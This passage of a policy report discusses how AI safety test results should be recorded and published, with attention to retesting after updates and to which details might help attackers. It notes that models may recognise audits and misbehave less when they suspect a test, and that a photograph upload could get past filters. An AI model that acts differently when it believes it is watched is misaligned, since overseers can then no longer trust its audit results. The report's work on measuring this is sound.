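The hospital might not be able to fill in every line. If it rents Northlight 3 from a cloud company, it may not know which checkpoint or filters it is using. It should then write "not known", so that readers don't take a blank to mean there were no filters.

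Even a complete record can't show whether the model behaved differently because it recognised a test. In 43% of Anthropic's automated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1, evidence from inside the model suggested that it treated the situation as a test and that this affected a real choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic published little about how this changed the model's behaviour. Suppose a model misbehaves 1% of the time when it believes a situation is real and 0.2% of the time when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 43% of audits, the audits will show a rate of about 0.66%, and the real rate will be about 1.5 times as high. A model could also misbehave more when it suspects a test, so the direction of the effect needs measuring.

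### Which changes call for a new test

A product update makes some old results unreliable but leaves others usable. A good record helps a tester to work out which ones.

| Change | Why the old result may no longer hold | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | It can weaken refusals or change behaviour on unrelated subjects | The model without filters, then the whole service |
| Filter update | The filter may miss different requests and block different harmless ones | The same harmful and harmless requests through the whole service |
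| New modality | A request may reach the model in a form that the filter can't read or the model refuses less often | Old requests in the new form, and requests divided between forms |
| New tool | The model can obtain information or take actions that it couldn't before | Ability, and refusals during complete tasks |

After a filter update, tests of the model without filters still hold because the weights are the same. Adding a tool also leaves the weights unchanged, but it may make the best system someone could build from the available parts more capable, so an old ability score can be too low.

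Developers already treat some updates this way. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) is a separate card for an October update, with its own sections on harmful requests, images and jailbreaks. OpenAI published *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) for a new variant later that month. The card for GPT-6.2 includes a change log, which helps readers notice when OpenAI has revised something.

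Retesting is especially important just before a launch, when the model may still be changing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, noted that OpenAI adjusted how readily the two models refuse high-risk requests after finding that their resistance to jailbreaks had got worse. SecureBio found that Astra without biological filters had a refusal rate of 2.1% before an update and 100% after it, so reporting either rate without the model version would be misleading.

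Under the Code of Practice, signatories should update their report on a model if a change seriously undermines their case that the risk is acceptable. The Code's examples include further training, access to new tools, more computing power at run time and new ways of integrating the model into systems. Better testing methods can also be a reason to update the report, even if the product hasn't changed. For example, a network attack that looked impossible in tests with 10 million tokens may succeed with 70 million.

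Repeating the full test after every change would be too expensive. A hospital that corrects a spelling mistake in its system prompt doesn't need another month of attacks by experts. It could run a fixed set of a few hundred requests after each small change, and repeat the full test if the results change by more than they normally vary. The four changes in the table need more testing than this, because each can cause failures that the fixed set wasn't designed to find.

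### Whether the detail helps attackers

Publishing the line about photographs in WardHelp's record would show attackers that photographs are worth trying, so the hospital should fix the gap first. But keeping the line secret would protect the hospital only for a short time, since anyone with an account can upload a photograph and see what happens. The secrecy would hurt a hospital considering the product more than it would hurt an attacker, because the hospital has less reason to experiment.

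Much of the record, including the test date, the kind of account and whether the filters were on, is of little use to an attacker. The wording of successful attacks, the exact filter thresholds and the full system prompt are more sensitive. A developer can leave these out and publish version numbers instead, as long as someone outside the company can check what the numbers refer to.

Under the Code of Practice, signatories send the EU's AI Office a full report on each model and publish a summary where this is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. They can remove details from the summary that would weaken their safeguards or reveal commercial secrets. If the report and summary use the same version numbers, the AI Office can check that a public claim matches the configuration in the full report.

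Outside evaluators are another option. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) acknowledges that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, partly because some of it could help malicious actors. Anthropic has begun giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's, and METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic wants such evaluators to hold no equity in the company they assess. Anthropic also publishes some of its own analysis in redacted form. Its *Risk Report* (2026) calls one model only "Model 2", so the public can read about the model's risks without learning which model it is.

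Both arrangements require the public to trust people who have seen more than the public has. A hospital can't ask the AI Office for the private record before it buys a chatbot, so the public version needs to include whatever determines whether the result applies to the hospital's wards. For WardHelp, that means at least the model version, the filters, the kinds of input tested and the date.
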